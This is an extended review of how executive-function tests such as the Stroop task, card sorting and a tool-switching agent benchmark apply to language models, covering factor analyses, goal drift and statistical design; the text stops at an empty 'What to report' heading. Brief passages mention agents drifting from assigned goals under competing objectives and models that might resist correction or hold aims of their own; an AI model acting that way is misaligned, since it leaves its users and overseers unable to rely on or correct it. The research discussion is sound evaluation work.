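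Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three psychological tests: card sorting, spatial working memory and abstract pattern puzzles. The models' average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. The researchers treat this as support for their tests, which they say also measure distinct abilities. But a correlation this high is poor evidence of distinctness, because the tests may be measuring general capability.

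Comparing each test with another measure of the same ability is more useful. Card sorting correlated at only 0.24 with a benchmark of how well models cope when the task changes during a conversation. Haznitrama and colleagues say this is because card sorting requires repeated switching, while the benchmark requires only one switch per item. They may be right, but the correlation could also be low because one of the tests doesn't measure flexibility. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.76, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

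### A general factor, or just size?

The same researchers also analysed the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. This shows how strongly models' scores on very different tasks rise and fall together, but it isn't direct evidence about executive function because the analysis didn't include the psychological tests.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two earlier studies that found the same thing. In 2023, Ryan Burnell, Han Hao and colleagues tested 29 models and identified three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, but their statistical model fitted the data poorly. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tried to divide the scores of 591 models into the human abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which Hendrycks and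 colleagues later used to define AGI. That division didn't fit, so they settled on a general factor plus one narrower factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even stronger general factor in 19 models. The table compares these studies with Kearns's own analysis of 4,395 models. The shares in the third column aren't strictly comparable, because those for Burnell's group and Kearns are shares of the variation the tests have in common, not of all variation.

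| Study | Models and tests | Share explained by the largest dimension | How much of that dimension size explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell's group | 29 models, language benchmarks | 33% | 49% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | 66% | 25% |
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 reasoning and language tasks | 72% | 47% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | Not reported |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | Not reported |
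| Hou and colleagues | 54 models, 13 psychological tasks | 39% | 64% |

In people, the first component of a set of mental tests typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation. Krakauer stresses that this is a statistical fact, and that a single underlying ability is only one possible explanation for it. Tests may also correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of many small processes.

Across models, tasks may correlate with each other simply because each correlates with model size. If two tasks correlate with size at *r*₁ and *r*₂ and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at *r*₁ × *r*₂. For example, if 13 such tasks each correlate with size at 0.6, every pair will correlate at 0.36, and the first component will explain (1 + 12 × 0.36)/13, or 41%, of the variation. That is close to the 39% in *CogBattery*, even though the tasks in this example share no ability.

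But size only partly explains the real scores. In the example, removing the effect of size would leave the tasks uncorrelated, and the first component would explain about 8% of the variation, or somewhat more by chance. In *CogBattery*, the first component still explained 27% after the same adjustment.

Kearns reached a stronger conclusion, that the general factor is a stand-in for model size, but the results suggest that the factor came largely from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns then fitted a statistical model in which abilities depend on size and scores rise along an S-shaped curve as ability increases. Three smaller factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same three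 figures.

The smallest of the three factors is the most relevant to executive function. It was strongest in the largest models and most closely tied to tasks that require tracking changes, such as following objects as they are shuffled. This resembles updating, although Kearns's study wasn't designed to test for it. The result suggests that factor analysis can find narrower abilities in models if there are enough models and suitable tasks.

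### Models are relatives

The usual statistical tests assume that the cases are independent, which language models aren't. Krakauer points out that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so early models do badly at almost everything and later ones do well. Developers also train their models on overlapping text and optimise them for well-known benchmarks. These practices can make scores correlate even without a common ability.

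Many models are also derived directly from others. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) note that a public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of which came from very few original ones. Related models resemble each other enough that *PhyloLM* (2024) correctly reconstructed the family tree of five models from the Mistral family, using methods from genetics to estimate the distances between them.

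Related models provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose 50 models come from ten families of five, and differences between families account for 80% of the variation in a score. These models would estimate the average score only about as precisely as 50/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 12, independent models. Hou and colleagues partly solve this problem by resampling and holding out whole families, but that leaves them with 23 families, which may share training data with one another. The six models that de Langis and colleagues tested came from only three families.

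Psychologists can try to recruit a cross-section of adults, but there is no agreed cross-section of language models, so it is also unclear what population a sample of models represents. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests. The population also changes quickly. In Krakauer's analysis of four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived. The second figure comes from only four models, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

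### When equal scores mean different things

Correlations across models matter for comparisons with people too, because they help to show whether measurement invariance holds. Sühr and colleagues express the relationship between an attribute and the score on a single test item as:

*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*

Here *X* is the score, *ξ* is the amount of the attribute, and *ε* is error. The loading *λ* is how much the score rises with each unit of the attribute, and *α* is the expected score when *ξ* is zero. Under full invariance, a person and a model with the same *ξ* have the same chance of getting any particular score.

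Suppose that *λ* is 10 for both people and models on a memory test, but *α* is 40 for people and 60 for models, because the models can still see the list. Ignoring error, a person who scores 70 has a *ξ* of 3, while a model that scores 70 has a *ξ* of 1, so the person has three times as much of the attribute despite the equal scores. If *λ* also differs, even a 10-point gap between two models can't be compared with a 10-point gap between two people.

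Researchers check this by estimating the loadings separately for people and models. Most of the evidence so far comes from questionnaires. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that models' loadings on a personality test differed substantially from people's. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes another study, in which three models tended to agree with statements regardless of content, even when the statements had opposite meanings. Some of the resulting scales looked reliable, but the answers didn't fit the human factor structure. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) therefore looks for the dimensions along which models' own answers differ, instead of assuming the human ones.

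For executive function, the closest evidence is Hou and colleagues' comparison of correlations between tasks. Digit span correlated differently with n-back and the Stroop task in models than in people, which is a reason to doubt invariance. The comparison isn't a full test of invariance, partly because the people and the models did different versions of the tasks. Sühr and colleagues point out that even a clear failure would leave open whether the test is flawed or the attribute is different, or absent, in models.

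Invariance can also fail between two models, for example if one solves flanker items by counting the letters and the other doesn't.

### Could the ability exist within a single model?

An ability can affect performance on several tasks without making scores on those tasks correlate across models, because correlations depend on how the models differ. Suppose every model in a sample had an equally good process for holding back a wrong answer. Their scores on inhibition tasks would then differ for other reasons, such as how well they read the format, and might not correlate across tasks at all. But switching off that process in any one model would still lower its scores on all the inhibition tasks.

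This is a good reason not to take the results from *CogBattery* as proof that models have no inhibition. But it doesn't show that they have it, which would require evidence from within a model.

One approach is to analyse many sets of answers from the same model. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Psychometrics*, using a questionnaire about online shopping. Each of their four models gave nearly the same answers every time, so the researchers started each run with a random answer to a random question and had the model continue. In three of the models, answers about the same attitude varied together and were distinct from answers about other attitudes. But a model with no lasting attitudes would produce the same pattern if it kept its answers consistent with earlier answers to similar questions in the same run.

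Haznitrama and colleagues instead compared which versions of their tests each model found hard. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the order of difficulty correlated with the human order at 0.72 and 0.79, about as well as one person's order typically agrees with another's. For the other eight models, the correlation was near zero or negative. The researchers suggest these two models share some structure with human cognition. However, more boxes or more rules could make a version harder for almost any system, whatever process it uses.

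Changing a model's internal processes would give stronger evidence. If weakening one process made a model worse on incongruent Stroop and flanker items and on no-go items, but not on digit span or items without conflict, we would have good reason to call that process inhibition. Gong's n-back experiments changed models' internal activity in this way but measured the effect on only one task.

Even if every model has such a process, that wouldn't justify ranking models by their Stroop scores. The reply assumes that the scores may differ for reasons other than inhibition, so someone who relies on it can't also conclude from a higher score that a model has more inhibition.

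## Does a failure show that a model cannot hold on to a goal?

GPT-4o often reads out colour words when told to name the colours they are printed in. This does not necessarily show that it has lost its goal, because people make the same mistake for at least two reasons. They may no longer be guided by the instruction, or they may be trying to follow it and blurt out the word anyway. Only the first is a failure of goal maintenance, and psychologists have worked hard to tell the two apart.

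### Knowing a rule and not following it

In 1996 the psychologist John Duncan and his colleagues described what they called goal neglect. *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* explains that a person with goal neglect can state a rule but makes no attempt to follow it. Duncan's group designed a task to detect this in patients with frontal-lobe damage, and then found it in ordinary people too. In the version that *Binet's Error* describes, pairs of letters and digits flash up in quick succession. The participant reports only the letters on one side, ignores the digits, and changes sides when a cue appears. People often fail even though the researchers first make sure that they understand and remember the instructions.

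Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, measured how often people fail to follow rules they have understood. They gave 88 adults two tasks with five rules each, and questioned them before each task until they could give the right response for every kind of display. The researchers counted a rule as neglected if a participant then got fewer than 25% of its displays right. The average rate of neglect was 28%. In 65% of these cases, the participant still recalled the rule correctly at the end, so forgetting can't be the main explanation.

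In earlier experiments, Duncan's group also found that people neglected a rule more often when the instructions contained more rules, even if they knew that the others wouldn't apply in that part of the test. They think that a person has to turn instructions into a mental programme for the task, and that complicated instructions can leave parts of it unbuilt. Scores on the rule tasks correlated at 0.57 with a test of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, compared with 0.38 for digit span and 0.35 for operation span.

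A language model's instructions normally stay in its context, so it can't forget them as a person can. Duncan's most convincing check is therefore much weaker for a model, because if a researcher asked GPT-4o what the task had been after a failed list, it could copy the answer from the prompt. The finding about extra rules would be easier to test. A researcher could add rules, tell the model that they won't apply, and leave the list of coloured words unchanged. The conflict between word and colour would be the same as before, so it couldn't explain a fall in accuracy.

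### Two causes of a Stroop error

Michael Kane and Randall Engle (2003) separated goal neglect from competition between responses by varying how many words in the Stroop task matched the colour they were printed in. When most words match, reading the word usually gives the right answer and little in the task reminds participants to name the colour, whereas when most words mismatch, nearly every item reminds them. In lists where 75% or 80% of the words matched, people with low working-memory capacity made more errors on the mismatched words than people with high capacity. In lists where most words mismatched, the difference was weaker and didn't appear consistently.

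Kane and Engle concluded that two processes are at work. A person who has lost the goal says the word by mistake. A person who still has the goal in mind has to resolve the competition between the word and the colour, and usually answers correctly but slowly. Morey and colleagues (2012), in *Goal-neglect links Stroop interference with working memory capacity*, also attribute the link between working memory and interference mainly to differences in how actively people maintain the goal. Friedman and Robbins describe a similar possibility for tasks in which participants must cancel a response when a signal is given. The stopping mechanism may work properly, but a person whose goal is inactive may not trigger it in time.

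In the PNAS Nexus paper, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had near-zero accuracy on mismatched words in mixed lists, which looks like the same failure to hold on to a goal. Kane and Engle's account would predict a fall in accuracy, since matching words do nothing to reinforce the instruction. But mixed lists could also lower accuracy in another way. Naming the colour of a matching word gives the same answer as reading the word, so the model's context fills up with answers that look like reading. A model that tends to continue patterns might then read the mismatched words too.

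A weakness of Kane and Engle's method is that changing the mix of items changes more than the need to remember the goal. Participants may learn that particular words usually appear in the matching colour, or settle into a fast rhythm that a rare incongruent item disrupts. Later experiments have shown that these effects are not the whole explanation, but a more direct approach is to keep the list the same and remind only some participants of the goal.

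### What reminders do

In *Providing goal reminders eliminates the relationship between working memory capacity and Stroop errors*, Hood and Hutchison (2021) tested 210 students on 216 Stroop items, 75% of them congruent. One group stopped every 12 items to say aloud that the task was to name the colour and not the word. A second group stopped as often to say something irrelevant about their psychology course, and a third had only ordinary rest breaks.

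The reminders affected which students made errors, but not the average number. With ordinary breaks, students with lower working-memory capacity had larger interference effects in their errors (a correlation of −0.33). With reminders, the correlation was 0.07, indistinguishable from zero. The group that said something irrelevant fell in between and didn't differ reliably from either of the other groups, so some of the benefit might have come just from stopping to speak.

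Hood, Charbonneau and Hutchison (2022), in *Once Established, Goal Reminders Provide Long-Lasting and Cumulative Benefits*, tried to settle this with longer gaps of 24 items. In their first experiment, every student said both the reminder and the irrelevant sentence, and the reminders didn't consistently help. In the second, each student said only one of the two. The correlation between capacity and errors was −0.40 among students who said the irrelevant sentence and −0.05 among those who said the reminder. The benefit wasn't detectable until the second reminder, and students with low capacity kept improving until about the fifth. After seeing the results, the researchers suggested that the irrelevant sentences in the first experiment may have taught students to ignore both kinds.

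Welhaf, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Can Goal Reminders Reduce the Stroop Effect in Older Adults?*, found a much smaller benefit. Among 78 adults aged 65 or over, the interference effect was 239 milliseconds with reminders and 251 without. Reminders reduced errors only for about the next 12 items, whereas Hood and colleagues found a larger benefit later in the gap between reminders than just after one. There is therefore fairly good evidence that reminders help people who are prone to goal neglect, but how much and for how long is still unsettled.

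Reminders also left most of the interference in place. Even people who had just said the instruction aloud were slower on incongruent items, as expected if the word keeps competing while the goal is active. Errors and slowing can therefore vary separately in people. Researchers can measure only errors in a model that answers directly, so they can't use reaction times to tell which process failed.

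Reminders could help test whether a model has lost the goal. The model could name the colours a few at a time and see either the instruction again or an irrelevant sentence between groups. If only the instruction restored its accuracy, loss of the goal would be the better explanation. If neither helped, the words were more likely interfering with naming the colours. The test would need several wordings of the reminder, since Qwen2-VL named colours less accurately when the prompt also told it to ignore the word.

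### How many colours did the models name?

GPT-4o's accuracy on mismatched lists falls too steeply with length for a constant risk of losing the goal at each word, as the earlier 3% example showed. In that example, the model never gets the goal back and makes no other errors. If *p* is its probability of losing the goal before each word, its average accuracy over a list of *n* words is:

(1 − *p*) × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ] / (*np*)

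The table compares the results for an illustrative *p* of 0.03 with the accuracies from PNAS Nexus and, for 20 words, TechRadar. The figures in brackets are the average number of colours named correctly, calculated as accuracy multiplied by list length.

| Words in list | Steady 3% loss | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% (4.6) | 91% (4.6) | – |
| 10 | 85% (8.5) | 57% (5.7) | – |
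| 20 | 74% (14.8) | 22% (4.4) | 76% (15.2) |
| 40 | 57% (22.8) | 15% (6.0) | 24% (9.6) |

To fit GPT-4o's scores, the rate of loss would have to be about 3% per word in a list of five but more than 10% in a list of ten.

GPT-4o got between four and six colours right whatever the length of the list (see the numbers in brackets). A simpler explanation might be that it names the first five or so colours and then starts reading the words. A longer list would then lower its percentage only by adding more words after that point. But the averages would look the same if its correct answers were scattered through the list.

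Claude's results are harder to explain this way. It named about 15 colours correctly in a list of 20, but only about 10 in a list of 40. If its chance of error at each word depended only on the word's position, it would have named about 15 of the first 20 correctly in the longer list too, and so at least that many overall. Something about the longer list as a whole must have made it less accurate, unless the difference is due to chance, which is hard to judge because the news reports give no margins of error.

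One possible explanation is that putting forty words in one picture leaves the model with a weaker record of which colour belongs to which word. The X strings show that crowding alone doesn't cause failure, but it might when a readable word competes with the colour. If so, errors should be scattered throughout a long list, including the first few words. Another possibility is that the model settles at the start on either reading the words or naming the colours, and chooses reading more often when the list looks like a block of text. Some lists would then be almost entirely right and others almost entirely wrong.

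The model's own mistakes may also make it more likely to keep reading, so errors would come in runs. This can't explain Claude's drop by itself, because the same thing would happen by the 20th word of either list. But it could magnify a small disadvantage that the longer list creates early on.

Accuracy at each position in each list would help to separate these explanations, just as step-by-step results showed Gemma 2 27B's drift in the n-back task. If GPT-4o named colours for several words and then switched to reading, that would be evidence that it failed to maintain the goal. If it read from the first word, it may never have adopted the goal. The card-sorting measure of losing a rule relies on the same distinction, since it counts errors only after a run of correct answers.

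### Which goal?

Even if GPT-4o does lose the instruction partway through a list, an instruction is only one kind of goal. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* criticises psychologists for assuming that a participant's only goal is the one in the instructions, which it calls the "single-goal misconception". A student doing a Stroop task also wants to earn some money, finish her degree and perhaps become a famous scientist, and she still has these goals when she mistakenly says "red" instead of "blue".

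For a language model, "goal" can mean at least three things. The narrowest is the instruction for the current task, such as naming print colours. Patel used this sense when he told Dolan that goal maintenance means holding on to an instruction and following it in any context, while filtering out interfering information. A Stroop failure is relevant to goals in this sense, provided the model understood the instruction and could see the colours.

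A goal can also be the objective of a long project, such as moving a company's records to a new system without losing any. Pursuing it involves choosing intermediate steps, checking results and returning to the main task after an interruption. An agent that makes a mistake on one step can still reach the objective if it notices the mistake, while one that follows every instruction can miss the objective because its plan was bad. A Stroop list doesn't require a plan, and the usual version gives no feedback that would let the model recover from a mistake.

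The third sense covers any stable aims of the model's own, meaning outcomes it tends to favour across many tasks whether or not anyone asks for them. A model's failure to keep naming colours for forty words is hardly evidence that it couldn't pursue such an aim for long. An instruction has to influence the model through its context, but an aim that came from training would, like any trained tendency, be present in the network every time it produces a token. Reading is also a trained tendency, and when a model fails the Stroop task, reading has overridden the instruction to name colours.

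### Do the scores predict performance on long tasks?

Patel's claim that long, complex interactions require executive control is a prediction. To test it, researchers would need to give the same models both Stroop lists and long tasks.

In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores on cognitive tests with their performance on standard benchmarks and in interactive language games. One such game was Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain other words. Tests of causal and logical reasoning correlated with both benchmarks and games, while tests of executive function correlated more with the games. This is some evidence that tests of executive function measure something that matters when a model has to keep to rules over several turns. But such games are short, and larger models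 tend to do better at everything, so the result doesn't show that executive function in particular predicts success on long projects.

Other researchers have measured drift directly. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024) found that two chatbots, LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, drifted noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing objectives. All the models drifted to some extent, but the best one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Yet the same model named only about ten colours correctly in a list of forty.

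The two results are compatible because the tasks differ in almost every way. The agent worked in text, had a goal that came up repeatedly as it acted, and didn't have to override a habit as practised as reading. But together the results are strong evidence that the Stroop score doesn't measure how long a model can hold on to a goal. Claude's trouble with forty words can't come from a general inability to follow an instruction for more than a few dozen steps.

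The studies agree on one likely cause of drift, a model's tendency to continue patterns in its context. Arike and colleagues found that drift was associated with this tendency growing as the context got longer. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* cites a 2026 study by Lee in which one departure from an agent's proper route made another more likely at the next step. If models also fail on long Stroop lists because early mistakes make later ones more likely, then failures on the lists and on long tasks would share a mechanism. That mechanism would be a tendency to imitate their own earlier output, which is different from weak inhibition.

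*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the research organisation METR, introduced the best-known measure of performance on long tasks, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR estimated a time horizon of a little under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and found that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months. Newer models manage much longer tasks. This progress shows that agents can keep track of enough of a project to finish it, but not how they do it, because better knowledge, planning and error-checking would all extend the horizon. No published study seems to have tested whether Stroop or flanker scores predict time horizons among models of similar general capability.

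### An agent that calls every tool

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* gives a detailed example of how laboratory scores and practical success can differ. Its main experiment adapts the idea behind card sorting to an agent that handles 90 requests about scheduling meetings. The agent has three groups of tools for looking up free times, which do the same job under different names. Only one group works at any moment, and calls to the others fail.

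Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. From turn 41, the test splits into three versions, in which A works again, B keeps working, or C works for the first time. The A and C versions each split again after turn 65. Nobody tells the agent about any of these changes. The version in which B keeps working is a control that shows how the agent behaves when nothing has changed.

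The main score, set-shifting accuracy, starts from the share of the agent's lookup calls that go to the working group after each change. Multiplying these shares together gives the score:

Φ = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₖ

A separate measure, task completion, is the share of turns on which the agent calls at least one tool from the working group, uses the other tools the request requires, and avoids forbidden actions. Calling tools that don't work carries no penalty.

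An agent that always calls the working group and one other completes every turn. But its share is 0.5 each time, so its set-shifting accuracy is 0.25 after two changes and 0.125 after three. GPT-5.5 behaved much like this. After the split at turn 41, it completed 87% to 100% of turns, but its accuracy was between 0.14 and 0.28. The table gives the results for the hardest of the three versions, in which group C works for the first time.

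| Model | Set-shifting accuracy | Turns completed | Turns with no call to the working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 66% | 34% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.06 | 60% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.15 | 39% | 57% |

The two measures rank the models differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro had by far the highest set-shifting accuracy but missed the working group on about a third of turns. It tended to commit to one group early and stay with it, so its performance depended heavily on whether that choice was right. GPT-5.5 called all three groups on about half of the turns, which lowered its accuracy but usually completed the task.

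GPT-5.5's low score was mostly not a failure to shift, because the model hedged between the groups whether or not anything had changed. In the control, where group B kept working, it sent only 52% of its lookup calls to B, the same share it sent to A when A started working again.

GPT-5.5 could also stop hedging when the prompt told it to reuse the tool that had last worked and to change groups after a failure. Its average accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86 with these instructions. DeepSeek's rose from 0.38 to 0.74, but the other two models hardly improved. In a separate experiment with five groups of tools, GPT-5.5 called all five when they were described as parts of one service, but only about one when they were described as rival providers. Its use of several tools therefore seems to be at least partly a response to what the situation appears to require.

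### Hidden weakness or wrong yardstick?

This gap may mean that practical success hides a real weakness. An agent with spare tools, retries and written notes can finish a job without ever settling on the right approach, just as GPT-5 could complete Stroop lists by running code. The weakness would then show up when the extra help ran out or became expensive. GPT-5.5's results partly support this. On the path where A worked, then B, then A again, and finally C, it completed only 69% of turns after the last change. It tended to call several groups, but these didn't reliably include C, which it had never seen work.

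The other reading is that the laboratory score measures something the job doesn't require. A person who rings three restaurants to find a free table isn't failing to concentrate on the right one. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* takes a similar view. It notes that extra calls protect against unreliable tools but cause delay and use the services more heavily, and it recommends reporting completion separately from how many groups an agent calls.

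The second reading better fits GPT-5.5's set-shifting accuracy, because the score was just as low when nothing had changed and a short instruction raised it sixfold. The missed turns, however, are failures on the task itself, and they were most common when the agent had to adopt something new. But failing to explore could cause them as easily as failing to let go of an old habit. The test used simulated tools and 16 runs per model, so we also can't tell from it how often such misses would occur in real work.

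It is less clear which reading fits the Stroop results. Models rarely need to name the colours in a forty-word image, and an agent that did could use code. But a model may well have to ignore a misleading heading in a long report, or follow an unusual definition that conflicts with the ordinary one, and no program can easily remove that kind of conflict. Patel's concern would be well founded if models with poor Stroop scores also made more mistakes on tasks like these than equally capable models with good scores.

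### What a pass would leave open

A high score would be just as easy to overinterpret. Suppose a model names every colour correctly in ten lists of forty mismatched words, 400 words in all. Its true lapse rate could still be as high as about 0.75% per word. At that rate, it would make seven or eight mistakes on average in a job with 1,000 steps. Those mistakes might not ruin the job if the model noticed them, but the Stroop task doesn't test whether it would.

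The time horizon also needs careful interpretation. A model with a day-long horizon at 50% reliability still fails half of day-long tasks. METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped from nearly an hour at 50% reliability to about 15 minutes at 80%.

The consequences of errors matter as well as their number. GPT-5.5's tendency to call several tools did no harm in the scheduling test because the tools only looked up free times. The same tendency would be dangerous with tools that send payments, because a payment might go out more than once. Set-shifting accuracy and completion would be the same in both cases unless the test counted the extra calls as forbidden actions.

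Goal maintenance is the ability to keep following an instruction, whatever the instruction is, so passing a test of it would not show that a model is safe. A model that is very good at it would also keep following a harmful instruction, unless something else made it refuse, and it might be slow to stop when a user changed their mind. Researchers have to test directly whether a model refuses harmful requests, accepts correction or has aims of its own.

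## How should an executive-function test for a model be designed and reported?

A test should start with the claim it has to support. For example, one explanation of GPT-4o's results in the experiment by Patel and colleagues is that the model loses its instruction partway through a long Stroop list. A researcher could test this claim on one dated version of a model that accepts images, answers without written reasoning and has no tools. The researcher would show it forty colour words printed in mismatched colours and tell it to name the print colours in order.

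The claim needs to be defined so that the results could contradict it. Losing the instruction here means naming at least four of the first five colours correctly and later switching to reading the words. A model that reads the words from the start never followed the instruction. If errors are as common at the start of the list as at the end, the claim is wrong. Sühr and colleagues complain that comparisons between models and people often can't fail in this way. On a personality test, for example, human averages are near the middle of the scale. A model that gives the same answer to every question can also score near the middle, because the reversed questions cancel out the others.

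Lin advises naming a score after the behaviour it records and using the human label only when there is evidence that the score means the same thing in people and models. "Colour naming in long lists" is therefore a better name for this score than "inhibition".

### One condition for each rival explanation

Ivanova (2023), in *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, recommends listing the other ways a model could arrive at its answers and adding a control for each. Her example is a test of everyday knowledge. One question says that a trophy won't fit in a suitcase because "it's too small" and asks which of the two is too small. By 2020, models got over 90% right. Other researchers then removed the first half of each sentence, which left nothing to reason about, and models still chose the right noun more often than chance because word associations were enough to answer some of the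 questions.

For the colour-naming test, six further conditions cover the main alternatives:

- The model names the colours of X strings that match the words in length, colour and order. Errors here suggest that it can't see the colours or keep its place.
- The model reads the forty words aloud. If it can't read them, a high colour-naming score doesn't show that it resisted them.
- The model names one colour per conversation. The researcher blanks out the other 39 words, so that size and position stay the same but the crowding disappears.
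- The model names eight colours at a time. Between groups it receives either the instruction again or an irrelevant sentence of the same length.
- The model follows a changed response rule, to show whether it can do more than the familiar procedure.
- The model receives the original task in at least ten different wordings.

The X strings and word reading have close precedents in tests for people. In *Cognitive and linguistic abilities and perceptual restoration of missing speech*, participants read 25 colour words, named the colours of 25 X strings and named the colours of 25 mismatched words.

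The changed rule could be to answer "blue" for red print, "green" for blue print, "yellow" for green print, and so on through a cycle of eight colours. If GREEN appears in red, the right answer is "blue". "Red" would mean that the model had named the print colour as usual, "green" that it had read the word, and "yellow" that it had applied the new rule to the word instead of the print. The new rule is harder even without a conflicting word, so the test should also have the model apply it to X strings.

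The order of the words matters too. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) showed 13 open models two words at a time that had no colours in common. If neighbouring words in a long list also have no colours in common, researchers can tell when the model has answered for the wrong word.

The instructions in that study were explicit, and included one not to read what the words say. But even a careful wording should be tested alongside others, since Qwen2-VL did worse when told to ignore the word. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) used thirty prompts, which combined three paraphrases of the instructions with ten layouts that differed in punctuation, spacing and capitals. Three paraphrases may be too few for colour naming, given how much Qwen2-VL's accuracy varied with the wording.

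### What each explanation predicts

The first six rows of the table explain a low score on the ordinary list, and the last row explains a high one.

| Explanation | X strings | Reading words | One word at a time | Restated instruction | Typical error under changed rule | Other wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses the instruction | High | High | High | Helps | The word, later in the list | Still low |
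| Word overpowers colour every time | High | High | Low | No help | The word, throughout | Still low |
| Can't tell the colours apart | Low | High | Low | No help | Answer for a similar colour | Still low |
| Loses its place | Low | Low | High | No help | Answer for a neighbouring word | Still low |
| Crowded words obscure the colours | High | High | High | No help | New rule applied to the word | Still low |
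| Misunderstands the question | High | High | Low | No help | New rule applied to the word | Some high |
| Has learned only the usual procedure | High | High | High | No room to improve | The print colour | Still high |

Real results will be less tidy than the table, because a model can have more than one of these problems. But the table shows which conditions would add most to the existing evidence. In the experiment by Patel's group, GPT-4o named the colours of X strings almost perfectly, and its word reading was "near-perfect" according to the abstract that Neuroscience News reprints. Poor colour vision and losing its place are therefore unlikely explanations. GPT-4o also scored 91% on lists of five mismatched words, which a model should have failed if it misunderstood the question or always gave the word instead of the colour. The main remaining explanations are loss of the instruction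 and crowding, unless a long list changes how the model interprets the question. Restating the instruction would help to separate them.

If restating the instruction helps, a further experiment could examine how the model loses it. Hu and Lewis wrote part of a model's n-back answers to see whether it would continue in the same way. In a colour-naming list, the researcher could supply the first twenty answers, either as the correct colours or as the written words, and let the model finish. If the model goes on to give the written words only when the supplied answers did so, its own early mistakes probably lead it away from the instruction.

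### How much do 800 answers tell us?

Twenty lists of forty words produce 800 answers, but a model that starts reading in the middle of a list will get many of the following words wrong together. The answers within a list are therefore not independent. If each list has *m* answers and any two answers in a list correlate at *ρ*, the design effect, as *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* defines it, is:

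1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With 40 answers per list and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 1 + 39 × 0.3, or 12.7. The 800 answers therefore carry as much information as 800/12.7, or about 63, independent ones. If every list were entirely right or entirely wrong, the correlation would be 1 and the 800 answers would carry only as much information as 20 independent ones.

Suppose the model gets half of the colours right. Treating the answers as independent gives a 95% interval of 3.5 percentage points either side of 50%, but allowing for the correlation of 0.3 widens the interval to about 12 points either side. Narrowing it to 5 points would take about 122 lists. The 0.3 is only illustrative, and researchers have to estimate the real correlation from their data. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

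Using the same lists in every condition recovers some of the lost precision. Suppose restating the instruction raises accuracy by 20 points compared with the irrelevant sentence. If each condition has its own twenty lists, the study would detect the benefit only about 60% of the time. If both conditions use the same twenty lists, and scores on those lists correlate at 0.5 between conditions, the chance of detecting it rises to nearly 90%.

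Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that many tests are too small to rely on the theorem. (Desi Ivanova is not the Ivanova who wrote the recommendations on AI psychology.) In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and allowing for related questions didn't solve the problem in small samples.

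The formula fails completely when a model makes no mistakes, because it then gives an interval of zero width. This could easily happen with the X strings. If the model completes all twenty lists perfectly, the Wilson interval, which is better for small samples, still allows a true rate of perfect lists as low as 84%.

Testing many conditions also produces false alarms. With six independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26% if no condition has any effect. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, corrects for this across all the comparisons between models and can resample whole lists instead of single answers. Lin recommends choosing one or a few main comparisons before collecting data and labelling the rest exploratory. Here the main comparison would be between the restated instruction and the irrelevant sentence.

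### What to report

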